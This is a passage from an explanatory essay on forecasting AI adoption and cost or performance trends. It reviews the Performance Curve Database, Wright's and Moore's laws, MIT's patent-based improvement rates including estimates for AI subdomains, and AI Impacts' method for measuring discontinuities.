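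The figure is higher still when people are asked whether they have ever used AI. Wham reports 75%, which is comparable to the chart's podcast line because that line counts anyone who has ever listened to a podcast. Comparing it with the line for households with internet access would be misleading. Esposito and Zhang compare the share of adults who use AI with the share of households that have internet access. This probably understates how far AI has spread, because one user is enough for a household to count. In May 2026, 61.8% of adults used generative AI. Among homes with two adults, the share with at least one user would be 61.8% if both adults always behaved alike, and 85% if each person's use were independent of the other's (1 − 0.382²).

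Measures of AI use are lowest when they count hours. Workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024, and estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours. Dividing 6.3% by the 39% of workers who had used it in the past week gives about 16% of a user's working time, or six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 15%, so most of the growth in hours came from new users. The share of hours was lower in August 2026, at 5.3%.

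Use is also uneven among people who do similar work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". AI has reached many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

Esposito and Zhang use surveys of computers and the internet at work that counted people rather than hours, so the results are not directly comparable to AI's 6.3% share of work hours. The nearest precedent in their paper is electricity in factories. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened, which is close to AI's share seven years after GPT-2. The resemblance is loose, because an hour in which someone consults a chatbot is not equivalent to an hour of motor power. But a forecast of how much work people will do with AI needs donors like the electricity series. Using the internet's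 count of users instead would make AI look much further along.

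## The Performance Curve Database: how unit costs fall

The Performance Curve Database records what one unit of a technology, such as a pound of polystyrene or a thousand bits of computer memory, cost each year. Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute compiled it to find out how well past costs predict later ones. Researchers have since used it to test thousands of forecasts against known costs, so AI forecasters can learn from it how large the errors in such forecasts usually are.

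### What got into the database

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses data on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. It measures progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. Each series had to keep the same functional unit throughout, give both the cost (or price) and the amount produced, and cover at least ten years without gaps.

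Subject to those rules, the team included whatever data they could find in research articles, government reports and market research. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, later removed series they considered too similar and added a few from elsewhere, which left 66 technologies. Of the 53 they analysed, 39 are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series stop around then. An equally weighted composite of all the series would mostly describe the chemical industry of the mid-twentieth century.

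The database had its own website at the institute, but its costs are also available in Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), which takes its figures from Farmer and Lafond and covers 1929 to 2013. Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies*, a mirror of that copy, lists one column for the year and one for each technology's cost. The copy has no production figures, so a forecaster can use it to test rules based on time but not rules based on output.

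Some of the "cost" series also measure physical inputs rather than money. The car series measures gallons of fuel per mile, the milk series cows per million pounds of milk, and the corn series acres per thousand bushels. The choice of measure matters because a car can become more fuel-efficient and more expensive at the same time. Converting units, such as pounds to kilograms, doesn't affect the percentage change from year to year.

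### Three laws of falling cost

Nagy and colleagues compared several rules for how the unit cost C changes. The three basic ones are:

- **Moore's law (generalised):** C = B e^(−μt), where t is time in years. Cost falls by the same percentage every year.
- **Wright's law:** C = B x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, meaning everything made so far. Cost falls by the same percentage each time x doubles.
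- **Goddard's law:** C = B q^(−s), where q is production in the current year. Cost falls by the same percentage each time annual output doubles.

The constant B sets the starting level of cost, and μ, w and s determine how fast it falls. With a Wright exponent w of 0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by about 20%, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80.

The rules suggest different causes for falling costs. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time regardless of what anyone does. People usually read Wright's law as learning by doing, where producers get better by making more. Goddard's law attributes falling costs to economies of scale, so a factory that cut its output would lose the gains. The team also tested Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule combining cumulative and annual production, and a rule combining cumulative production and time.

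### Forecasting costs that were already known

Nagy and colleagues compared the laws by hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data before a past year and forecasting the cost in later years. They repeated this for every possible starting year and target year. The law combining time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it. The other five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors.

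The errors were large at first and grew steadily. The square root of the error, measured in logarithms, followed a straight line:

√|error| = a + b × (years ahead)

Across the five laws, a lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. Middle values of a and b imply that a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. The 2.5% annual growth given in the paper's abstract is the slope b, and the error in the cost itself grows much faster.

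Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was worse over short periods, and the combination of cumulative and annual production was worse over long ones. Moore's errors grew slightly faster than Wright's, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. However, the test of Wright's law used actual production figures for the future years. A real forecaster would have to predict production first, and errors in that prediction could easily cancel such a small advantage.

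The choice of technology mattered far more than the choice of law. The value of a varied by 0.27 between technologies but by only 0.03 between laws, and b varied by 0.033 between technologies and 0.004 between laws. A forecaster building a composite should therefore spend more effort on choosing donors than on choosing a law. The most predictable technologies included beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium, whose costs fell by no more than about 4% a year. Their errors were small partly because their costs fell so slowly, so predictability alone is a poor reason to pick a donor for AI.

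### Why the two leading laws nearly coincide

Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why time and cumulative production can predict cost almost equally well. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = A e^(gt). Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and substituting this into Moore's law gives:

C = B (x/A)^(−μ/g)

This is Wright's law with w = μ/g. If production grows at a steady rate, it completes the same fraction of a doubling each year, so the two laws describe the same curve.

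*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the logarithm of the cost of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell by 0.446 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.634. From these figures, Sahal's formula predicts a Wright exponent of 0.446/0.634 = 0.70, close to the direct estimate of 0.68. Nagy and colleagues found similar agreement across their 62 technologies.

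Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when growth in production changes. If growth in cumulative DRAM production had halved, Wright's law would have predicted that costs would fall by about 19% a year, while Moore's law would still have predicted 36%. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such changes to tell which law would be right. AI may well provide another example, since spending on it cannot keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely.

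The best evidence on what causes costs to fall comes from American military production in the Second World War, when the government placed orders because of the war, not because prices had fallen. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) finds that production experience and outside technological progress contributed to falling costs in roughly similar proportions. The direction of cause is harder to establish in ordinary markets, because lower prices also increase demand. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) still call it an open question which forecasting method is best.

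### Why experience curves seldom do better

Lafond and colleagues looked at Wright's law again with 51 technologies. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production:

ln Cₜ − ln Cₜ₋₁ = −w (ln xₜ − ln xₜ₋₁) + noise

Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate than Moore's. The difference appeared mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

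Part of the explanation is that cumulative production is very smooth. A bad year can cut annual output sharply but barely changes the total made since the technology began. Lafond and colleagues show that if output grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, the volatility of growth in cumulative production is about σ√tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For output growing at 10% a year, this is only 22% of σ. Cumulative production therefore grows at a nearly constant rate, and a forecaster who already knows the date learns little more from it.

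Averaging Wright exponents can also be misleading. The exponent for milk is 2.59, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the number of cows needed for a given amount of milk by 83%. That is a larger drop than for computer memory, where a doubling cuts the cost by 38%, but cumulative milk production grows by only 0.7% a year and would take about a century to double. A forecaster who applied milk's exponent to a technology whose cumulative production doubles every year would predict that its cost falls by 83% a year.

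The milk exponent also depends on a guess about how much was produced before the records begin. Most records begin long after production did, so Lafond and colleagues estimated the earlier total by dividing the first recorded year's output by the average growth rate of output. For slow-growing products this estimate is very large, which makes later growth in the total look slower and the exponent higher. Annual rates of cost decline avoid this problem, so they are safer to average across donors.

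### How quickly forecasts become unreliable

Farmer and Lafond's main contribution is a formula for how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be. They treat cost as a random walk with drift:

ln Cₜ = ln Cₜ₋₁ − μ + nₜ

Each year the logarithm of cost falls by μ, the drift, plus or minus a random shock nₜ. Each shock is permanent, so the next year's fall starts from the new level. In the regressions Nagy and colleagues used, by contrast, cost is expected to return to a fixed trend line after a shock.

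To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it. The expected squared error is:

E[(error/K)²] = ((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (h + h²/m)

K is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, estimated from the same m changes. The term h comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term h²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. The two terms are equal when h = m, so drift error contributes more than future shocks once the forecast covers more years than the data. The fraction at the front accounts for uncertainty about K, and the formula applies only when m is greater than 3.

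Suppose a product's price fell from $100 to $60 over five years and that K is 0.10. Only the first and last prices affect the estimated drift, which is ln(100/60)/5 = 0.102. The forecast for ten years later is $21.60. With m = 5 and h = 10, the formula gives 2 × (10 + 20) = 60. The typical error in the log price is 0.10 × √60 = 0.77, or a factor of 2.2, so one typical error either way gives a range from about $10 to $47. The table shows the factor for other cases with the same volatility.

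| Yearly changes in the data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to shocks in neighbouring years, which tend to go the same way. They added a parameter θ to account for this, and a value of 0.63 matched the observed errors. With 20 yearly changes, the adjustment raises the factor for ten years ahead from 1.5 to 1.7.

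Technologies that improved faster also had more volatile costs, which makes them harder to forecast. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was roughly 0.02 + 0.76μ, where μ is the average rate of improvement. This relationship accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. Five technologies (transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) improved much faster than the rest and strongly influence the fit, but a version using logarithms still accounts for 73%.

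A technology whose cost halves every year has a drift of 0.69, which implies a volatility of about 0.55. A forecast based on five yearly changes has a central estimate of a 32-fold fall in cost over the next five years. A typical error in either direction puts the fall anywhere between 3-fold and about 370-fold, even before the adjustment for neighbouring shocks. If AI costs behave like those of earlier fast-moving technologies, a single number for five years from now provides very little information.

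### The thirteen technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they dropped the 13 of the 66 whose costs did not show a statistically significant fall, at the 10% level, over their whole record. These included crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year.

Restricting the pool from 66 technologies to 53 makes it look more favourable. In the paper's table, the average drift rises from about 0.09 to 0.11, and the median rises less, from 0.06 to 0.07. The bottom of the range changes more. All 53 technologies became cheaper, so no mixture of them can produce a constant or rising cost.

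The test also uses information that a forecaster would not have had, because someone judging a technology after five years could not know whether its whole record would show a significant fall. Selecting technologies by their final outcome removes those whose early progress stalled, which are the cases that someone extrapolating AI's recent price cuts most needs to see. Even among the 53 technologies that passed, progress at horizons beyond 11 years tended to be slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to show this.

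Whether a technology passes the test can depend on the years covered. A 40-year series for magnesium passed, with costs falling by 4% a year, while a separate 19-year series showed almost no change and failed. The 53 selected series also still include duplicates, with two for low-density polyethylene and two for aluminium.

Farmer and Lafond checked their analysis by repeating it 10,000 times with a random half of the technologies, and found the same pattern of errors. But they drew each half from the 53 technologies they had kept, so the check cannot show how dropping the other 13 affected the errors. Our World in Data's copy includes all 66, so a fairer test would keep every technology that was improving in its first five years, whatever happened afterwards, and measure the errors from there.

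The original collection has a similar bias. Lafond and colleagues warn that the database comes from published experience curves and is not a representative sample of technologies. It probably contains few failed technologies, and the ten-year rule would have excluded short-lived products anyway.

### Do all technologies follow one process?

Individual cost records are too short to test a forecasting method on their own, so all of this research relies on what Nagy and colleagues call their key postulate, that costs come from processes that are "generic except for technology-specific differences in parameters". In Farmer and Lafond's version, every technology follows a random walk with drift, but each has its own μ and K. A donor pool requires a similar assumption, because one technology's past is informative about another only if the two have something in common.

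The evidence for a common process is fairly good. Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the size their formula predicted, and the scaled errors from different technologies and horizons fell close to a single bell-shaped distribution. Errors also shrank as Farmer and Lafond used more years of data, up to 16, as expected if each technology's drift stays roughly constant. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that later costs of renewable energy have mostly stayed within the method's 95% ranges.

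The model may also be too simple. θ averaged about 0.25 when measured in individual series, well below the 0.63 needed to match the forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond could not establish whether the model was correctly specified, and thought θ probably differs between technologies. They also cited research in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggested that Moore's law may hold only over periods of 50 years or less.

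A technology's drift can change for reasons that appear only when its costs are broken down. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of onshore wind farms into turbines and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs fell by 4% a year while the other costs showed no lasting decline, so they expect the price of wind power to approach a floor. The same could happen with AI in business. Suppose that running a model and checking its work each cost $50, and that the cost of running the model falls by 30% a year while the cost of checking stays the same. The total falls by 15% in the first year but by only 4% in the sixth. A forecaster who extended the first year's rate would badly overestimate the savings.

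A technology may also change so much that its earlier record is no longer relevant. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any mathematical description of cost is likely to fail when this happens.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 29 capabilities of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the best products improved by more than about 26%, and found that 78% of advances lasted a single year. This result doesn't rule out the random walk model, because a random walk with large independent shocks would also produce mostly one-year jumps. Farmer and Lafond had hoped that extra data would produce better forecasts than simple trends. M'Hamdi and Jeong added 20 indicators of competition and product variety to the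 histories of 204 capabilities, but their forecasts of later advances did not improve.

The main limitation for composite forecasts is that Farmer and Lafond's tests offer no support for borrowing the drift from other technologies, as a composite analogue does. Farmer and Lafond use other technologies to judge how large the error will be, but estimate the drift from each technology's own past.

The table suggests that the pool's average is an imprecise guide to any one technology's drift, which has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across the 53 technologies. Five yearly changes at a volatility of 0.10 estimate a technology's own drift with a standard error of about 0.045 (0.10/√5). Weighting the two estimates by their precision in the standard way would give the technology's own record 92% of the weight and the pool's average 8%. After only one yearly change, the technology's own record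 would get 69%. Donors therefore help most when a technology has no price history or its prices are very erratic. A forecaster of AI prices can give donors less weight with each new year of data.

### What counts as one unit of AI

All of these calculations need a unit that stays the same over time, and Farmer and Lafond call finding one a ubiquitous problem. Electricity comes close, because a kilowatt-hour in 1950 is still a kilowatt-hour today, although the figures don't reflect improvements in safety and cleanliness. Television sets are harder to compare because a modern set is a much better product than an early one. Nagy and colleagues make the same point about transistors. AI has at least three candidate units, each with a different weakness.

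Companies charge for language models by the **token**, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Token prices are public and easy to collect. But a token from a better model is worth more, and newer models often write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the cost of an answer can rise while the price per token falls.

**A completed task** is closer to what customers want than a token is. In an invented example, a model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, so each success costs 4 cents. Its successor costs $5 per million tokens, uses 8,000 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so each success costs 5 cents. The cost per success has risen by 25% even though the price per token has halved. This calculation assumes that recognising a failure is free, which is seldom true of legal advice or computer code.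 Comparing costs across years also requires the tasks to stay the same, but people give better models harder work.

**A fixed benchmark score**, such as 75% on a particular science exam, holds measured ability constant while the price changes. This is the closest equivalent to a kilowatt-hour, but the score loses its meaning if the questions leak into the training data. The series can begin only when some model first reaches the score, usually at a high price, and it stops being informative once every cheap model reaches it. Few scores are likely to stay informative for the ten years the database requires. Joining several benchmarks into one series would bring back the problem of a changing unit.

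Wright's law also needs a count of everything produced so far, and it is unclear what that count should include. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, points out that forecasters don't know how much experience with one variant of a technology carries over to others. For AI, cumulative production could mean the tokens from one company's models or from all models, and might or might not include earlier systems such as translation software. Each choice gives a different growth rate for cumulative production and therefore a different exponent. A forecaster who uses Moore's law doesn't need this count, but still has to choose a unit of cost and use it throughout.

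## Performance measures and patent-based improvement rates from MIT

A battery can improve by storing more energy per kilogram even if its price stays the same. Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collect records of this kind of improvement. Magee told MIT News that the work began with the observation that many technologies were improving more slowly than Moore's law. The group has measured improvement rates directly for 30 technologies and estimated them from patents for 1,757. The larger set includes many kinds of software, so it appears to contain technologies more similar to AI than those in the other datasets.

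### One function and one body of knowledge

The group studies technology domains, which are sets of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific knowledge. Incandescent bulbs and LEDs both produce light, but they rely on different physics, so they are separate domains. Domains with the same function can improve at very different rates. The measured rate is 14.3% a year for sending information electrically and 65.1% for sending it optically.

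The researchers take their figures from scientific articles, magazines and industry reports. As Triulzi and Magee (2020) explain in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, they keep only record-breaking values and, where a series is long enough, only those after 1976, to match their patent data. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of performance:

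ln q(t) = ln q₀ + k(t − t₀)

Here q is performance in year t, q₀ is performance in the starting year t₀, and the slope k is the improvement rate. The equation is Moore's law with performance rising instead of cost falling. The table shows nine of the 30 domains, and its last column converts k to ordinary yearly growth, e^k − 1.

| Domain | Measure | Years covered | Rate k | Ordinary yearly growth |
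|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical information transmission | Data rate × distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 65.1% | 92% |
| Wireless information transmission | Data rate | 1970–2009 | 50.4% | 66% |
| Integrated circuit processors | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36.3% | 44% |
| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 33.0% | 39% |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 29.3% | 34% |
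| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 9.5% | 10% |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7.0% | 7% |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% | 3% |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 1.2% | 1% |

*Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists rates from 3.1% to 65.1% for the original 28 domains, which the group studied using 71 measures. The group later added permanent magnets and hybrid corn. Only three of the 30 series continue past 2009.

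Nine of the 30 measures include cost. Performance per dollar is the inverse of cost per unit, so a forecaster can compare the improvement rates for these nine with the cost declines in the Performance Curve Database if both are adjusted for inflation. The other 21 measures don't include cost, and neither do the car and corn series in that database.

Some measures also combine several qualities. The measure for industrial 3D printing multiplies printing speed by build volume, then divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. When quantities are multiplied, their values of k add up, so the rate of 37.6% is the sum of the rates for five qualities, which average about 7.5% each. That average is about the same as the rate for batteries, whose measure covers only one quality, even though the combined rate for 3D printing is five times as high.

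Keeping only record-breaking values can hide stagnation. If nobody beats a record for 20 years, those years add no points to the series and do not lower the fitted rate. Such pauses are common. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, covers eleven series with 18 plateaus and 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average. The project picked these out by eye, so the counts are approximate.

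### Time predicts performance better than patent counts

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of predicting performance in the original 28 domains. An exponential trend over time fitted all 28 well (r² above 0.7). A power law based on patent numbers, which is Wright's law with patents in place of production, fitted nine very poorly (r² below 0.5).

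Sahal's argument from the cost data explains why patent numbers track performance in some domains. If patent numbers grow exponentially, they contain the same information as the date. Magee, Basnet and colleagues report in their 2014 draft that where patent numbers did not grow exponentially, performance still followed its exponential trend. They therefore describe Wright's law as "a shadow of Moore's Law" when designs change, though they accept that experience may matter more for a single design made in one factory.

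This is good evidence against using patent counts to predict progress, but weaker evidence that effort doesn't matter, because patents are a crude measure of effort. A series of records also can't fall, so a reasonable fit with time is easy to achieve.

Patent counts do not predict which domain will improve faster. The group's patent set for wind turbines has about 2,500 patents and its set for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has about 1,800, but MRI improved at 47.5% a year and wind turbines at 9.2%. A surge in AI patents is therefore a poor reason to forecast faster progress in AI.

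### Information technology has accelerated

Before the domain studies, Koh and Magee (2006) assembled six long series on information technology, covering storage density, data transmission and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. Each series follows a function through successive technologies. The calculation record, for example, runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

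Koh and Magee fitted a constant exponential rate to each series. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption with a more flexible curve:

q(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The constants α and β set the level and pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by |λ| × ln 2 years each year, or about four months per decade when λ = −0.05. Nagy and colleagues found a significantly negative λ in all six series, so they rejected constant exponential growth in each.

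The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. With a negative λ, performance becomes infinite at a finite date, which is physically impossible. The estimated dates were also too uncertain to be useful. After a penalty for extra parameters, two exponentials joined at a break, with the second faster than the first, scored better in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to choose between the curves. These curves nearly coincide over the historical data but diverge widely a few decades later.

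A function's performance can accelerate over a century even if each domain improves at a steady rate, because the function may move from a slow domain to a faster one. A single domain's rate may therefore suit forecasts of AI over a few years, while the long series are better precedents for several decades, when other methods may replace current ones. The acceleration may also be peculiar to information technology. Koh and Magee later studied energy technologies, and a passage quoted by the blog Nintil describes those technologies' rates of progress as consistent over time.

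### From 30 domains to 1,757

Measuring a domain takes a long search for data, and many technologies have no usable series. The patent sets for the 30 measured domains contain about a tenth of the 5.3 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, therefore estimated the remaining rates from patents. The procedure has four steps:

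1. **Group the patents.** Each patent has codes in a US classification system and an international one. Patents that share a particular pair of codes form a domain.
2. **Count citation paths.** Patents cite earlier patents, which creates chains of citations. The number of paths through a patent is the number of chains leading into it multiplied by the number leading out. A patent with three chains on one side and four on the other lies on 12 paths.
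3. **Adjust for citation habits.** Patents in some fields cite more than others, and new patents have had little time to attract citations. The researchers compare each patent's count with its counts in 1,000 shuffled networks, then rank the result from 0 to 1 among patents granted in the same year. This rank is the patent's centrality.
4. **Convert centrality to a rate.** The researchers average centrality across the domain and apply an equation fitted to the 30 measured domains.

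The equation comes from Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*. With c as the average centrality, it is:

k = e^(6.22c − 4.97) × a small correction

The correction raises the result by 11–17% in the measured domains. Solar panels, for instance, have a centrality of 0.488, which gives an estimated rate of 14.4% before the correction and 16.1% after it, compared with a measured rate of 9.5%. An increase of 0.1 in centrality multiplies the estimated rate by 1.86, so small differences near the top of the scale have large effects.

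This version averages the centrality of the earlier patents that a domain's patents cite. Singh and colleagues instead use the centrality of the domain's own patents three years after filing. Either version probably works because a central technology can draw on advances in many other fields. MRI, for example, can benefit from better computers and magnets.

Singh and colleagues' estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for managing networks of client and server computers. The average is 19.2%, and 83% of domains have estimated rates below 25%. The 20 fastest domains are all software.

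### What 228.8% a year means

A rate of 228.8% has two possible meanings, which lead to very different forecasts:

| Meaning of 228.8% | Improvement after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, e^(2.288t) | 9.9-fold | 93,000-fold |
| Ordinary yearly growth, (1 + 2.288)^t | 3.3-fold | 380-fold |

The rates are exponents. Singh and colleagues define the rate as k in e^(kt), and Triulzi and Magee calculate the measured rates as slopes on a logarithmic scale. Benson's 2014 thesis, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, which supplied many of the measurements, equates about 36% a year with doubling every two years. That fits an exponent better than ordinary annual growth, since 36% gives a two-year factor of 2.05 as an exponent and 1.85 as ordinary growth.

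Exponents and ordinary growth rates hardly differ for slow technologies (an exponent of 1.9% is also 1.9% in ordinary growth), so it is easy to miss when the two are confused. In its summary of the study, the US technology think tank ITIF (2020) presents the rates as plain percentages and gives the highest as 288.8%, apparently a misprint. Read correctly as an exponent, 288.8% would mean an 18-fold improvement each year.

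### How well the estimates match measured rates

Triulzi and colleagues repeatedly fitted their equation to 15 randomly chosen domains and used it to predict the other 15. They repeated this with the patents available at different dates to check that the relationship was stable. Centrality explained 64% of the variance in improvement rates. An earlier model by Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, had a correlation of 0.76 with the measured rates, or 58% of the variance. (Barry and colleagues give 0.76 as the share of variance, but the significance level they report fits a correlation.) The main advantage of centrality is its stability over time and across domains.

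The remaining errors are large. Triulzi and Magee list measured and estimated rates for all 30 domains. About half of the estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate, and nine are off by more than a factor of two. These are the domains used to fit the equation, so estimates for other domains are probably worse.

| Domain | Measured k | k estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuit memory | 43.2% | 45.4% |
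| Wireless information transmission | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Optical information transmission | 65.1% | 37.5% |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 12.4% |
| Permanent magnets | 4.8% | 17.9% |
| Electronic computation | 33.0% | 102.0% |

The error for electronic computation matters most for AI. That domain has a centrality of 0.78, while no other measured domain exceeds 0.68, so it is the only one that tests the equation near the top of the scale. The equation's estimate for it is three times the measured rate. Over ten years, the estimated rate implies a 27,000-fold improvement, compared with 27-fold at the measured rate.

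The fastest software domains are even further outside the range of the measured domains. On the measure that Singh and colleagues use, a rate of 228.8% requires a centrality of about 0.9, while the highest value among the measured domains is 0.76. Researchers have rarely measured performance in software, so there is little data to test whether the equation holds at these values. The rates may be real, but they are extrapolations. The estimates for ordinary hardware are safer because their centrality lies within the measured range.

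Changes in patenting can also distort an estimate. Barry and colleagues tested the patent method on hybrid corn, which was not one of the original 28 domains. Yields rose 1.2% to 2.4% a year, depending on the data source. The patent-based prediction of 1.5% agreed with field trials only when the researchers used patents filed before 2008, because patenting practices changed that year. The 2020 equation gives a rate of 4.8% for corn, four times the measured 1.2%, even though corn was by then among the domains used to fit it.

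### Estimates for AI

Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, recalculated centrality with patents granted up to 2020 and applied the equation to 19,978 AI patents. Among applications, natural language generation had the highest improvement rate, 196%, or about 7-fold a year. The rate was 138% for predictive analytics, 47% for computer vision and 10% for brain–computer interfaces. Among techniques, rule-based machine learning had the highest rate, 92%, and deep learning was below average. They concluded that several other techniques were likely to improve faster than deep learning.

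Later events support only part of this ranking. Language generation advanced very quickly after 2020, as the method predicted, but it did so through deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT and its successors. Rule-based machine learning has had no comparable success. The study's categories include deep learning as a technique and language generation as an application, so a language model belongs to both and has two very different estimated rates.

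It is also unclear what would improve 7-fold a year. Rezazadegan and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed performance measure, which makes their results "tricky" to validate. Accuracy cannot be the measure, because a system that answers 50% of questions correctly can at most double its score. Its errors or its cost per correct answer could fall 7-fold, but the patent data do not indicate which to forecast.

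Centrality may be more useful as a feature for choosing donors, since a forecaster can calculate it for any domain in advance. However, a rate of 196% implies a centrality of about 0.89 for language generation, which is outside the range of the measured domains. A forecaster who matched on centrality alone would put all the weight on electronic computation and predict improvement at that domain's measured rate of 33%, or 1.4-fold a year, while the equation gives 7-fold a year for the same centrality.

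A forecaster who builds a composite from the 30 measured domains should average the values of k, not the levels of performance. If batteries and optical transmission each get half the weight, their average k is 36%, which gives a 37-fold improvement over ten years. Setting both technologies' performance to 1 at the start and averaging their levels ten years later would give a 337-fold improvement, almost all of it from optical transmission.

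## AI Impacts' record of discontinuities in technological progress

The improvement rates measured at MIT describe steady progress. AI Impacts, which compiled the list of plateaus in the last section, also looked for cases where a technology jumped far ahead of its earlier trend, mostly between 2015 and 2020. According to its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the aim was to learn how likely AI is to make such a jump on the way to human-level ability. A jump would arguably be more disruptive and dangerous than gradual progress and cause larger shifts in power.

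### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure:

1. Find a technology that may have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin.
2. Choose a measure it might have affected, such as cotton ginned per worker per day, and collect the record values over time.
3. Decide whether the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential, and calculate its rate from its first and last points.
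4. Work out how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the new record, and subtract the years that had actually passed.

For a straight-line trend, the calculation is:

size of jump = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the old record

Because of the subtraction, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress does not count as a jump. The researchers call jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. They call a jump robust if they judge that it clearly departs from an established trend.

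The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how this works. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* tracks the average speed of a 140-character message. Until 1858 messages crossed by ship, and the record rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, or about 0.211 knots a year. The 1858 cable reached about 455 knots:

(455 − 14.15) / 0.211 − 2 ≈ 2,085 years

The estimated size of the jump depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If ship speeds were growing exponentially, at 1.7% a year, the cable's 32-fold improvement was equal to about 203 years of progress at that rate. Both estimates are large, but they differ by a factor of ten.

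The first cable failed after six weeks. Its replacement in 1866 was 78 times faster, but the reported jump, 1,335 years, is smaller than the first cable's. This is because the earlier trend now included the first cable, which had raised the average rate from 0.2 knots a year to 26. Measured against an exponential trend, the second cable's jump is only 12 years.

Whether a technology shows a discontinuity also depends on the measure. The telegraph caused one of the largest jumps on record in the speed of short messages, but none in overall telecommunications performance. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the 1858 transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of data a system can carry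 by the distance, and finds no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. A note added to the page in 2023 warns of uncorrected errors, but says they probably don't affect this conclusion.

### Ten events, 63 events or 88 discontinuities

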